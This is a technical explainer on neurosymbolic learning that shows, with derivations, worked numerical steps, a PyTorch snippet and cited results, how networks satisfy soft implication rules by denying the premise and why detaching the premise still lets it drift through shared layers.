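# How a detached premise classifier can still change through shared network layers

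## Soft implication constraints and how a network satisfies them by denying the premise

A soft constraint is a logical rule expressed as a number that grows the worse a neural network's outputs break the rule. Training pushes this number down. The technique belongs to neurosymbolic learning, the branch of machine learning that combines neural networks with symbolic logic. It is attractive because a single rule, such as "if it is a raven, it is black", applies to a million photographs at once, whereas labelling them all takes a great deal of work.

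Many such rules are implications. An implication has a premise (the "if" part) and a consequent (the "then" part), and it counts as true whenever the premise is false. A network can therefore satisfy a rule about ravens perfectly by never predicting "raven". A common fix stops the rule's training signal from reaching the premise directly. But many networks compute the premise and consequent from the same internal layers, and the rule still changes those layers, so the premise may still change.

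### One network, two outputs

Suppose a network takes a photograph and returns two numbers, one for "raven" and one for "black". Its early layers, called the shared layers (also trunk, backbone or encoder), turn the photograph into a list of features, perhaps fifty or several hundred numbers. Two small final parts, the heads, each use this list to compute one of the outputs. In the simplest case, a head multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get a score called the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. We call the resulting value a for the premise "raven" and c for the consequent "black".

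Training adjusts the parameters, which are all the weights and biases in the heads and shared layers, to reduce a loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are bad. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss grows as that parameter grows. Each gradient step subtracts ε times the gradient from the parameters, where the learning rate ε is a small number such as 0.001. A soft constraint adds its own loss to the ordinary loss on labelled examples, and each step then uses the gradient of the sum.

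van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, write out what a rule contributes to such a step. For each output that the rule mentions, they multiply two factors: how fast the rule's loss changes with the output, and how fast the output changes with the parameter. Then they add up the products. The first factor depends only on the logic and the current truth values. The second depends on the network, and for a parameter in the shared layers it is generally nonzero for both outputs.

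### Two ways to lower the loss

Classical logic makes the raven rule false in one case only, that of a raven that is not black. Fuzzy logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1, needs a formula that agrees with this at the corners and fills in everything between them. A popular choice is the Reichenbach implication, whose truth value is

1 − a + ac.

With a = 1 and c = 0 the formula gives 0, and the other three corners give 1. The constraint loss is the shortfall from full truth:

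L = 1 − (1 − a + ac) = a(1 − c).

A photograph that gets 0.9 for raven and 0.2 for black therefore costs 0.72. The two derivatives are

∂L/∂c = −a and ∂L/∂a = 1 − c.

Gradient descent moves against the sign of the derivative, so it raises the consequent with strength a and lowers the premise with strength 1 − c. Raising the consequent because the premise is high mirrors modus ponens (it is a raven, so it is black), and lowering the premise because the consequent is low mirrors modus tollens (it is not black, so it is not a raven). *Semi-Supervised Learning using Differentiable Reasoning* (2019) split the gradient of a rule into these two parts and showed that the modus ponens part is larger exactly when a exceeds 1 − c. The same paper describes a global minimum of the rule's loss at which the premise is 0 and the consequent is 1 on every input, so the network would classify nothing as a raven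 and everything as black.

van Krieken and colleagues give a milder example. A network starts at 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black, and gradient descent on the two values could end at about 0.3 for raven and 1 for black. The rule now holds, but the network has half lost its raven. A short calculation explains the figure. If the two values can move freely in very small steps, each step shrinks a² and (1 − c)² by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. When c reaches 1, a is the square root of 0.11, or 0.33. A start at 0.4 for raven and 0.3 for black goes the other way: the premise falls all the way to 0, and black stops at 0.43. Which half of the rule gives way depends on which side of the line a + c = 1 the network happened to start.

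Training moves logits, so the gradient for each probability is multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which is a(1 − a) at the premise and c(1 − c) at the consequent. The constraint loss therefore pushes the premise's logit down with strength a(1 − a)(1 − c) and the consequent's logit up with strength ac(1 − c). The ratio of these strengths is (1 − a)/c. If c is close to zero, as it will be for a class the network has never learned to recognise, the upward push almost vanishes but the downward push does not. With a = 0.67 and c = 0.001, the premise's logit falls about 330 times as fast as the consequent's rises.

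A network can satisfy "if P then Q" vacuously by making P false, and this can be the right correction. van Krieken and colleagues point out that most things in the world are neither black nor ravens, so when a network classifies something as a raven that is not black, the "raven" label is most likely the error. They tested this on handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images and rules such as "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". With the product operators, which include the Reichenbach implication, only 8% of the rules' gradient went to the consequents, but accuracy still rose to 96.5%, from 95.2% without rules. About 99% of the downward pushes on premises were correct, but this is close to what chance would give, because "both images show a zero" is false for about 99 in 100 random pairs.

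They also tried the Gödel implication, which sends no gradient to the premise. Accuracy was 95.0%, and only 11% of the gradients on consequents were correct. This is only weak evidence against blocking the gradient to the premise, because the Gödel formula also raises the consequent at full strength even when the premise is 0.1, whereas the Reichenbach formula would raise it at a tenth of that strength.

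### The missing sixes

The clearest measurements of vacuous satisfaction come from a task that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) devised in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed all the labels from the sixes in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and replaced them with a rule: if an image rotated by 180 degrees reads as a 9, the upright image is a 6. The same digit classifier classifies the rotated image for the premise and the upright image for the consequent.

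In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested a range of neurosymbolic methods on a version of this task, with 10,000 training samples, five passes through the data and ten runs of each method. A single score for "rule satisfied" would hide the problem, so they reported two rates on the test images of sixes. The first is the share of turned sixes that the network does not classify as a 9, which makes the premise false, and the second is the share of upright sixes that it classifies as a 6.

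| Method | Overall accuracy (%) | Premise false (%) | Sixes recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| MatLP | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

The plain network recognised no sixes, and its 88.4% accuracy was close to the ceiling of about 90% for a classifier that never outputs "6". It classified two thirds of the turned sixes as nines, which gave the rule a basis for identifying sixes. After training with Semantic Loss, which penalises a network according to the probability that its outputs satisfy the rule, the network classified none of the turned sixes as nines and none of the upright ones as sixes. The rule held on every image, but overall accuracy fell twelve points below that of the plain network. Logic Tensor Networks, which use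 fuzzy logic, did little better on the sixes and worse overall.

For a single implication between two independent outputs, Semantic Loss equals −log(1 − a + ac), the negative logarithm of the Reichenbach value. The logarithm scales the push to lower the premise a and the push to raise the conclusion c by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Because the network starts with no labelled sixes, c is tiny, and the gradients on the logits strongly favour denying the premise. Takemura and Inoue did not measure this, but the derivation fits their result.

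Two methods did learn the sixes. DeepStochLog, which expresses rules as a probabilistic grammar, recognised 97.7% of them, and its results on the premise were close to the plain network's. MatLP, Takemura and Inoue's own method, encodes the rules as a matrix and ties each output of the network to one logical statement. They argue that the network can then satisfy the rule only by actually classifying the digits. But in their results, MatLP recognised 92.3% of the sixes while the premise was false on 77.7% of the turned sixes, compared with 33.0% when no rule was used.

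The effect is stronger in the mirrored task, where the nines are unlabelled and the rule's premise is that a turned image reads as a 6. DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of the nines, but the premise was false on 99.0% of the turned images, compared with 18.1% for the plain network. A network can therefore learn to recognise the consequent and stop recognising the premise in the same training run, so a good score on the consequent does not show that the network still recognises the premise.

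### Four clusters and the weight of irrelevant samples

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) reports an older and much smaller experiment with a network of just the kind described above. The toy data set had four clusters of points. Each point had a colour (blue, green, red or gray) and a shape (circle, square, triangle or star), and the two always went together, so every blue point was a circle and every circle was blue. The network had one hidden layer and two linear heads, one for shape and one for colour, and it received labels only for shape. He, Dai and Li added a single rule through the Reichenbach formula, "if blue, then circle" in one run and "if circle, then blue" in another.

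Before training with the rule, the network assigned the colours correctly. Afterwards, it no longer classified any point as blue. In one of the two cases it also got shapes wrong, even though it had shape labels to train on. He et al. attributed these errors to the rule's loss overriding the ordinary loss, and named the general tendency implication bias.

Their explanation is that most points in the set are neither blue nor circles, so the rule is irrelevant to them. When the premise a and the consequent c are both near zero, the derivative with respect to the premise has magnitude 1 − c, close to its maximum of 1, while the derivative with respect to the consequent has magnitude a, close to 0. Training on these points therefore lowers the premise and hardly raises the consequent.

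The sigmoid weakens this effect but does not remove it. Suppose an irrelevant sample has a = 0.1 and c = 0.1, and a relevant one has a = 0.9 and c = 0.5. The irrelevant sample pushes the premise's logit down with strength 0.081, and the relevant one pushes the consequent's logit up with strength 0.225. The relevant sample's push is stronger, but with 99 irrelevant samples for each relevant one, the pushes on the premise add up to about 8.1 and those on the consequent to about 1.1.

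Each of those 99 pushes is correct on its own, since a sparrow is not a raven. They cause harm because the network uses the same parameters for every input. The easiest way to lower "raven" a little on 99 sparrows is to lower the bias of the raven head, which also lowers "raven" on the raven. Ordinary labels would correct this, but the toy data set had no labels for colour.

Takemura and Inoue applied their rule only to images of the missing digit, six, so there were no irrelevant samples to push the premise down, but it still collapsed under Semantic Loss. Vacuous satisfaction has at least two causes, an imbalance across samples and an imbalance within a single sample whose consequent is still near zero.

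### Repairs

To fix this, He and colleagues reweight the samples. They either drop samples whose rule loss falls below a threshold or square each loss so that small ones count for less, reasoning that a small loss usually means the rule does not apply to the sample. The gain varies widely by task. On CIFAR-10 photographs arranged into addition sums, with one labelled image per class, the threshold version reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 19.0% for the unweighted fuzzy loss. On CIFAR-100, with rules such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish" and ten labelled images per class, the threshold version reached 45.6%, compared with 45.2% for a network with no rules.

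A related repair applies a sigmoid curve to the Reichenbach formula. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a dissertation, reports that this balanced the two gradients and outperformed the other implications in experiments. However, both repairs transform the rule's loss or truth value as a whole, so they change each sample's weight. Within a sample, the ratio of the gradient that lowers the premise to the gradient that raises the consequent doesn't change.

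Li and colleagues change that ratio by attaching a trainable weight, called a dual variable, to each half of the rule, so that training can determine which half should satisfy the rule for each input. In their experiment, the method recognised 97.7% of the unlabelled sixes, with the premise false on 49.7% of the turned images. Semantic Loss recognised none of the sixes and made the premise false on 97.0% of the turned images. When Takemura and Inoue tested the dual-variable method, it recognised 0.0% of the sixes, with the premise false on 96.9%. The two set-ups differ, but the results disagree too much to treat this repair as dependable.

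The problem still occurs in recent work. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to turn pictures of a grid game into statements such as "the agent is in this cell" and "there is a rock in that one". In one game, the agent slides over ice until something blocks it, and one rule says that if the agent stops in a cell away from the border, the next cell along holds a rock. The encoder can satisfy this rule by reporting no agent anywhere. When the researchers let the rules' gradients flow into premises as well as consequents and trained on 3,200 recorded games, the encoder's F1 score for the agent (a measure that combines missed and false detections, with 1 as perfect) averaged 0.00 over ten runs. An encoder that always put the agent in the wrong cell would get the same score, so the result shows that the encoder failed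 to locate the agent, but not whether it reported no agent at all.

Their remedy is to detach the premise, also called applying a stop-gradient. The program uses the premise's value to compute the rule's loss but treats that value as a constant when computing gradients, so the rule can no longer lower the premise through the premise's own output. On the same 3,200 games, the F1 score over all concepts was 1.00 with the premise detached and 0.30 when it was not.

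## What detaching the premise blocks and what it leaves open

Detaching the premise cuts one connection in the network and leaves the others in place. In the raven network, both heads take the same features, h, as input, and the constraint loss a(1 − c) combines their outputs, a and c. Training computes the gradients by going backward through these steps, from the loss to the parameters. This backward pass can follow only connections that the forward computation used, so it has only a few possible routes.

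### Where the rule's gradient can go

| Route from the constraint loss | Parameters it changes | After detaching the premise's output |
|---|---|---|
| Through a | Premise head | Closed |
| Through a and the premise head | Shared layers | Closed |
| Through c | Consequent head | Open |
| Through c and the consequent head | Shared layers | Open |

The route through the consequent head into the shared layers is the one that can still change the premise, because the premise head reads its features from those layers. For a single parameter w in the shared layers, the full gradient of the constraint loss is

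∂L/∂w = (1 − c) ∂a/∂w − a ∂c/∂w.

Detaching the premise removes the term with ∂a/∂w and leaves the term with ∂c/∂w unchanged. Without detaching, for the photograph with 0.9 for raven and 0.2 for black, the rule pushes the premise's logit down with strength 0.072 and the consequent's logit up with strength 0.144. If the two heads have weights of similar size, about two thirds of the rule's push on the shared layers comes through the consequent, and detaching removes none of that part. Whether the remaining push raises or lowers the premise depends on how the two heads use the shared features.

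The table assumes that each output has its own head. In the missing-sixes task of Takemura and Inoue, one digit classifier supplies both the premise (a 9) and the consequent (a 6). Digit classifiers normally end in a softmax, which turns ten logits into ten probabilities that add up to 1. The gradient that raises the probability of "6" on an image therefore also lowers the other nine logits, including the one for "9". The rule pushes the logit for "9" down with strength a·p₆·p₉, where p₆ and p₉ are the probabilities of "6" and "9" on the upright image. Detaching the premise's output does not prevent this from changing the premise's weights, because the gradient arrives through the consequent. The push is tiny while the network gives "6" almost no probability, and it grows as the network starts to learn the sixes.

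### The code, and what "constant" means in it

In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the repair takes one word:

```
h = shared_layers(photo)
a = sigmoid(premise_head(h))
c = sigmoid(consequent_head(h))

rule_loss = a.detach() * (1 - c)
loss = label_loss(a, c) + rule_weight * rule_loss

loss.backward()      # compute the gradients
optimizer.step()     # change the parameters
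```

The call `a.detach()` returns the same number as `a`, without the record of how the network computed it. The rule's loss is therefore the same with or without the call, and only the backward pass differs. The label loss still uses `a` itself, so photographs labeled "raven" still train the premise. Writing `a = a.detach()` before computing the label loss also stops the labels from training the premise, and this mistake is easy to make and hard to notice.

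Detaching the premise *a* holds it constant for only one backward pass. At the next step, the network recomputes *a* from shared layers that the rule has just changed. The logged constraint loss can therefore fall because the conclusion *c* went up, which is the purpose of the rule, or because *a* went down. Distinguishing the two requires logging *a* separately.

When part of a loss is detached, training may no longer lower the reported loss value. *Cascading Circle Loss* (2026), a paper on training search systems for legal documents, works through a case where this helps. Its loss contains a score s multiplied by a weight, which is the distance from s to its target r. With r = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the score is too low and should rise. But the ordinary gradient includes the effect of the weight shrinking as s grows, and this pushes the score further down. Detaching the weight makes it a constant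 0.3 in the gradient calculation, so the score rises.

In that loss, the weight and the score are the same quantity, so detaching reverses the direction of the gradient. In a(1 − c) they are different outputs, so detaching only removes the gradient with respect to a and leaves the derivative with respect to c at −a. A small enough descent step using the full gradient always lowers a(1 − c), but a step using the detached gradient can raise it if changing the shared layers to raise "black" also raises "raven" enough.

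### No gradient, fixed weights, fixed function

"The premise is detached" sounds a lot like "the premise cannot change". Between the two lie several conditions that people often run together.

Detaching the premise output a blocks only the gradient that would flow back through it from the rule's loss. The premise head's weights can still change, because the label loss trains them or because the consequent shares a softmax with the premise.

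Fixing the premise head's weights is a stronger condition, but the premise can still change. Suppose the head has fixed weights of 2 and −1 and no bias. A photograph with features 1.2 and 0.4 gets a logit of 2.0, which gives a premise of 0.88. If an update from the rule then changes the shared layers so that the same photograph has features 0.9 and 0.8, the logit falls to 1.0 and the premise to 0.73.

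A fixed function gives the same photograph the same premise before and after training. Everything between the pixels and a must therefore stay the same, or the changes must cancel. For example, if an update doubled every feature and halved every weight in the premise head, a would not change. Even blocking gradients to all of these layers is not quite enough, because weight decay and normalisation statistics can alter layers that no gradient reaches.

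These distinctions hardly matter when the premise and the consequent come from two separate networks, because detaching the premise's output then stops the rule's gradient from reaching any parameter the premise depends on. With shared layers, detaching ensures only the weakest of the three conditions, and whether the premise function stays fixed has to be measured.

### Other places for the stop

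A programmer can stop the gradient elsewhere, such as at the input of the premise head or the consequent head, by passing that head `h.detach()` instead of `h`. The head can still learn, but its gradient doesn't reach the layers below.

*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement in a robot controller. The module that outputs movements reads stop-gradient copies of values inside a large vision-and-language network, so the loss on its movements doesn't train that network, though other losses still do.

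The table below assumes that the heads are separate and that a stop-gradient at a head's input blocks gradients from both the labels and the rule, as it does when the program runs each head only once.

| Place of the stop | Can the rule lower the premise through the premise head's weights? | How the rule can still change the shared layers | Labels that still change the shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
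| Premise's output, in the rule's loss | No | Through the consequent | Raven and black |
| Premise head's input | Yes | Through the consequent | Black |
| Consequent head's input | Yes | Through the premise | Raven |
| Premise's output and consequent head's input | No | Not at all | Raven |

A stop-gradient at the premise head's input does almost the opposite of protecting the premise. Training on the rule can still lower the premise's predicted probability by lowering the premise head's bias. Gradients through the consequent can still change the features that the premise head reads. Gradients from the raven labels, which used to keep those features useful for recognising ravens, no longer reach the shared layers.

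Stopping the gradient only at the consequent head's input still lets the rule change the shared layers through the premise, which makes the network worse at recognizing ravens. Detaching the premise's output as well prevents this. The rule then trains only the consequent head, which has to predict "black" from whatever features the shared layers have learned from the "raven" labels.

The stop can also apply to the rule alone. The program runs the consequent head on `h` for the labels and again on `h.detach()` for the rule, and heads are usually small enough that this adds little computation. The labels for "black" still shape the shared layers and can change the premise's output just as the rule could, but those updates at least train the features to predict "black" correctly.

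### A rule that comes already detached

Some logics block the gradient to the premise without an explicit detach. The Gödel implication has the truth value 1 if a ≤ c, and c otherwise. Its derivative with respect to c is 1 when a > c and 0 otherwise, and its derivative with respect to a is always 0. The premise still affects the loss. At c = 0.5, a premise of 0.51 gives a loss of 0.5 and a premise of 0.49 gives none, but this change is a jump, which the gradient doesn't capture. The premise therefore turns the gradient on the consequent on or off, whereas in the detached loss a(1 − c) it scales that gradient.

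This makes the digit experiments of van Krieken and colleagues the closest thing to an early test of a detached premise, and their network's outputs shared layers. A digit classifier computed 50 features for each image, and a second output, "same", used the features of two images to estimate whether they showed the same digit. Three kinds of rule connected the outputs: two zeros are the same digit, an image that is the same digit as a zero is a zero, and "same" does not depend on the order of the images.

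The classifier reached 95.0% accuracy with the Gödel operators, no real change from its accuracy without rules, which varied by about 0.2 points. The share of correct gradient on the consequents was 11%, about what guessing would give.

Most of that run's failure probably comes from using the minimum to combine a rule's truth values over many pairs of images, rather than from detaching. With the minimum, only the pair with the lowest truth value received any gradient. A similar run with the same minimum, but with an implication that can lower the premise, scored 95.3%, which is hardly better.

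A second comparison dropped the minimum and summed the logarithms of the truth values over all pairs. The Gödel implication scored 90.5%, well below the network without rules. The Łukasiewicz implication, min(1 − a + c, 1), scored 96.0%. When a exceeds c, the Łukasiewicz implication raises the consequent and lowers the premise with equal strength. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the derivatives of the two implications differ only with respect to the premise, and they take the result as a sign that a rule needs its premise gradient.

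This comparison no longer holds once the loss takes a logarithm, because differentiating the logarithm divides by the truth value, which is c for Gödel and 1 − a + c for Łukasiewicz. Suppose a = 0.1 and c = 0.001, so the network is fairly sure that neither side of the rule holds. The Gödel loss is −log c, the same as the loss for an example with a positive label, and it pushes the consequent's logit up with strength 0.999. The Łukasiewicz loss pushes it up with strength 0.0011, about 900 times less, and a detached a(1 − c) would push with 0.0001. So besides leaving the premise alone, the Gödel run trained the network as if the consequent were labelled true whenever a was even slightly above c.

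The Łukasiewicz run supports this reading. It beat the baseline even though only 7% of its gradient on the consequents was correct, hardly more than the 5% in the Gödel run. Incorrect gradients on the consequent seem to be tolerable when they are weak or when something counteracts them.

When premises are detached, something must still lower the outputs that the rules raise. In these rules, "same" is the consequent of one rule and part of the premise of another, and so are the digits. With ordinary gradients, one rule raises an output and another lowers it. If every premise is detached, no rule directly lowers its own outputs. The digits still compete with each other through the softmax, but only the few labelled pairs directly lower "same". Detaching all the premises at once is therefore a bad choice for a set of rules in which each output appears on both sides.

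### When the premise is the part that is wrong

The case against detaching the premise rests on the experiments and on an argument about evidence. Suppose a network reports a raven that is not black. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) list four possible responses: trust "raven" and correct the colour, trust "not black" and correct the bird, distrust both, or accept that this is a white raven and change nothing. Detaching the premise always leads to the first response, so the rule can never correct "raven", which they consider the more likely error because ravens are rare.

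The strength of this argument depends on how often the premise classifier is right when it reports a raven. Suppose 10 photographs in 1,000 show ravens, and "black" is still untrained and low everywhere, so every reported raven breaks the rule. A classifier that finds nine of the ravens and mistakes 5% of the other photographs for ravens makes about 59 reports, of which about 50 are false alarms. Lowering the premise is then the right correction in roughly 85% of cases, and a detached rule would mostly teach the network to label things that aren't ravens as black. If the classifier still finds nine ravens but mistakes only one in 1,000 of the other photographs, it makes about one false alarm, and correcting the colour is right about nine times out of ten.

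In the missing-sixes task, the nines had labels and the sixes had none, so there was good reason to trust the premise but not the consequent. The same goes for the four clusters of He and colleagues, where the network had the colours right until the rule spoiled them. He and colleagues expect lowering premises to do the most harm when labels are few or the set of rules is incomplete, because nothing then shows that a premise was wrongly denied. They also note that learning "not a raven" is of little use to the network, because it doesn't indicate what the thing is instead.

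Having few labels is also a reason against detaching. Detaching stops the rule from correcting the premise, but labels still can, so little is lost where the premise has plenty of them. Where it has almost none, the rule may have been the only thing that could correct a false alarm, in which case nothing corrects it after the detach. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* leaves open the general question of whether the method should prefer one correction or leave the choice to the data, for example when a network classifies a traffic light as both red and green. Detaching the premise favours one correction, and the reason for favouring it has to come from outside the rule.

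The 2020 paper has further evidence for lowering premises, which also bears on the shared layers. Van Krieken and colleagues trained with one type of rule at a time. The rule that two zeros are the same digit has the digits only in its premise, so it can never supply a positive example of a digit. Lowering premises accounted for 95% of its gradient. The network trained with this rule reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the rule with a digit as its consequent and 95.0% without rules. They conclude that the first rule helps by finding counterexamples.

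But the best result for a single rule, 95.8%, came from the one about the order of the images, which does not mention digits and so sends no gradient through any digit output. It can only have improved digit recognition by changing the features shared by the "same" and digit outputs, and some of the gain from the two-zeros rule may have come the same way. The differences are less than a point, so they are only a hint. Neither paper measured premise drift, which is how far the premise's output on a given image moves because of updates from the consequent. The change in the shared features happened to help digit recognition here, but nothing in the set-up ensured that it would.

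## How one update to the consequent moves the premise

A short gradient calculation shows whether the rule's update to the consequent raises or lowers the premise, and by how much. It starts with one small step of plain gradient descent on one photograph, then extends to photographs outside the training batch and to the Adam optimiser, a common alternative to plain gradient descent.

### The coupling between the two outputs

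Call the premise's logit p and the consequent's logit q, so that a = σ(p) and c = σ(q). For a photograph x, let ∇q(x) be the list of rates at which q changes as each parameter of the network grows, and let ∇p(x) be the same list for p. With the premise detached, the gradient of the constraint loss a(1 − c) goes through q alone, so it equals

(∂L/∂q) ∇q(x), where ∂L/∂q = −a c(1 − c).

A step of size ε subtracts ε times this list from the parameters. Now take any photograph x′, which may be x itself or a different one. To find how the step changes the premise on x′, multiply the change in each parameter by the rate at which p(x′) responds to it, and add up the products:

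Δp(x′) ≈ −ε · K(x′, x) · ∂L/∂q, where K(x′, x) = ∇p(x′) · ∇q(x).

The number K is the coupling between the two outputs. Putting in the derivative gives

Δp(x′) ≈ ε · a c(1 − c) · K(x′, x).

Everything multiplying K is positive, so the premise rises when the coupling is positive, falls when it is negative, and does not change when it is zero. The factor a c(1 − c) is at most 0.25. For a given premise, it peaks at c = 0.5, where the network's prediction for the consequent is most uncertain.

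Without detaching, the change has two terms:

Δp(x′) ≈ −ε [ ∇p(x′)·∇p(x) · ∂L/∂p + ∇p(x′)·∇q(x) · ∂L/∂q ].

Detaching removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. On the training photograph itself, the second term can raise or lower the premise, but the first can only lower it, because ∇p(x)·∇p(x) is a sum of squares and ∂L/∂p = (1 − c)a(1 − a) is positive.

Each head's weights affect only that head's output, so only the shared parameters contribute to K. If the premise and consequent use separate networks, K is zero.

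Several researchers have published the same calculation for other purposes. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, showed that a gradient step on one example changes the loss on another by minus the step size times the inner product of the two loss gradients, plus an error of order ε². Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, proved a version for predicted probabilities. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren splits the change into the step size and three other factors. The first depends on the current prediction on the observed example, the second on the inner products of the logit gradients, and the third on the gap between prediction and label on the training example. The third factor corresponds to ∂L/∂q.

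The thesis illustrates the formula with handwritten digits. One deliberately large training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" on an image of a 9, but hardly changed the prediction on an image of a 0. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to language models, but only to the first token of an answer, because the formula describes a single prediction and an answer is a sequence of predictions.

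The inner products of parameter gradients form the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how very wide networks train. For a network with several outputs, the kernel assigns a matrix to each pair of inputs. The diagonal entries measure how training an output changes that output, and the off-diagonal entries, such as the coupling K, measure how training one output changes another. In a network of ordinary width, K depends on the current parameters, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out for the kernel in general, so a value computed at one step may not hold a thousand steps later.

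### Linear shared layers

The coupling becomes easy to read if the shared layers are a single matrix W. The features are then h = Wx, and the heads, here without biases, compute p = u·h and q = v·h. The entry of W in row i and column j changes p at the rate uᵢxⱼ and q at the rate vᵢxⱼ. Multiplying the two rates and adding over all entries gives K = (u·v)|x|², so

Δp = ε · a c(1 − c) · |x|² · (u·v).

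The rule raises the score for "black" by moving the photograph's features slightly in the direction of v. The premise head applies its own weights, u, to the same features, so its "raven" score also changes unless u and v are perpendicular. If u·v is negative, the update that raises the "black" score lowers the "raven" score. If u·v is positive, the "raven" score rises, including on photographs of other things, so the head becomes too likely to classify them as ravens.

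The formula is exact for this network because the detached step does not change u, and p is linear in W when u is fixed.

### A worked step

Suppose a photograph has two pixels, x = (1, 0), and W is the identity matrix, so the features equal the pixels. Let u = (2, 0) and v = (−1, 1). The step size is 1, which is far larger than in practice but keeps the numbers readable.

The premise's logit is 2 and the consequent's is −1, so the network gives 0.881 for "raven" and 0.269 for "black", and the constraint loss is 0.644. The loss derivative at the consequent's logit is −0.881 × 0.269 × 0.731 = −0.173. Since |x|² = 1 and u·v = −2, the premise's logit changes by 0.173 × (−2) = −0.346. This lowers the logit from 2 to 1.654 and the output for "raven" from 0.881 to 0.839, although the program detached the premise.

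Without the detach, the derivative at the premise's logit is 0.077. It adds a contribution of size 0.077 × |u|² = 0.307 through W and another of size 0.077 × |h|² = 0.077 through the premise head's own weights.

| Source of the change in the premise's logit | Not detached | Detached |
|---|---|---|
| Shared layers, through the consequent | −0.346 | −0.346 |
| Shared layers, through the premise | −0.307 | 0 |
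| Premise head | −0.077 | 0 |
| Total | −0.730 | −0.346 |

The total of −0.730 is a first-order estimate. The actual change without the detach is −0.705, because the changes to W and u interact slightly at this step size. By either figure, detaching prevents only about half of the fall.

The falling premise also accounts for part of the apparent progress on the rule. The step raises the consequent's logit by about 0.520, of which 0.346 comes through W and 0.173 through the consequent head. To first order, this lowers the constraint loss by 0.173 × 0.520 = 0.090. The fall in the premise lowers it by a further 0.077 × 0.346 = 0.027. So about 23% of the reduction comes from the network assigning a lower probability to "raven". Without the detach, the share would be about 32%. The first-order total of 0.117 is close to the actual fall in the loss of 0.119.

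When the coupling is negative, the premise's share of the first-order reduction is

(1 − a)|K| / [ (1 − a)|K| + c·S ],

where S = ∇q(x)·∇q(x) is the consequent's coupling with itself. In the example, K = −2 and S = 3. The share grows as c shrinks. If those two couplings stayed the same and the network had a = 0.67 and c = 0.001, as it might for a class it has never learned, the share would be 99.5%. Plain gradient descent would hardly move anything in that case, since a c(1 − c) is only 0.0007. But what little progress it made on the rule would come almost entirely from denying the premise, with the detach in place.

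With a positive coupling, a detached step can increase the constraint loss. To first order, this happens when K/S is greater than c/(1 − a). At a = 0.5 and c = 0.05, any coupling above a tenth of S is enough. If the constraint loss doesn't fall while the consequent is rising, this kind of drift may be the cause.

### Photographs outside the batch

For a second photograph x′, the linear formula needs one change, with x·x′ in place of |x|²:

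Δp(x′) = ε · a c(1 − c) · (u·v) · (x·x′).

The values a and c still belong to the training photograph x. In the worked example, a photograph with pixels (0.6, 0.8) that wasn't in the batch starts with a premise logit of 1.2. The step lowers that logit by 0.6 × 0.346 = 0.208, and the premise falls from 0.769 to 0.730. A photograph with pixels (0, 1) has no overlap with x, so its premise doesn't change. If the pixels are centred so that some are negative, a photograph can also have pixels (−1, 0). Its logit rises from −2 to −1.654 and its premise from 0.119 to 0.161, so the same step that lowers the premise for one raven makes a false alarm on another photograph more likely.

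Raw pixel values are never negative, so x·x′ is never negative. With a single linear layer and uncentred pixels, one step therefore moves "raven" in the same direction on every photograph that overlaps with x, whatever the photograph shows. A batch update averages the changes from its individual photographs. Photographs with a high premise value and an intermediate consequent value contribute most.

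Nonlinear layers make the effect more selective. Suppose the shared layer consists of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that is off for a photograph has no gradient there, so the coupling becomes

K(x′, x) = (x·x′) × (the sum of uⱼvⱼ over the units j that are on for both photographs).

If two photographs activate no units in common, an update on one does not affect the other. The sum can be negative for one pair of photographs and positive for another, so a single update may lower the premise on some ravens and raise it on some crows. In such a network, u·v taken over all units no longer determines whether the premise rises or falls.

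Fort and colleagues measured how far one example's update reaches in trained image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, loss gradients agreed most between images of the same class. They agreed less between images from different classes in the same family of five related classes, but still more than between images of unrelated classes. The average agreement also fell to zero at a shorter distance between images when the classifiers were trained with a higher learning rate.

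These measurements are only indirect evidence of the coupling. They use loss gradients, so they depend on the error on each image's label as well as on the inner product of the logit gradients, and they come from one classifier with no separate premise and consequent. But they suggest that premise drift will be largest on photographs that resemble those where the rule is active. A validation set without such photographs could miss most of the drift.

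In Ren's digit experiments, the ranking of digits by how strongly they responded to training on a given digit stayed fairly stable for most of the run, even as the kernel's overall size changed a lot. If couplings between two heads are similarly stable, the small changes from single updates can add up.

### What Adam changes

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter with small but consistent gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. If the scale factors are fixed for the length of one step, the coupling becomes a weighted sum,

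K = ∇p(x′) · P ∇q(x),

where P holds one positive scale factor per parameter. *Changing the Kernel During Training Leads to Double Descent in Kernel Regression* (2023) derives this replacement for the tangent kernel in general. Each parameter still pushes the premise in the same direction as before, but the sizes of the pushes change, and so their total can change sign.

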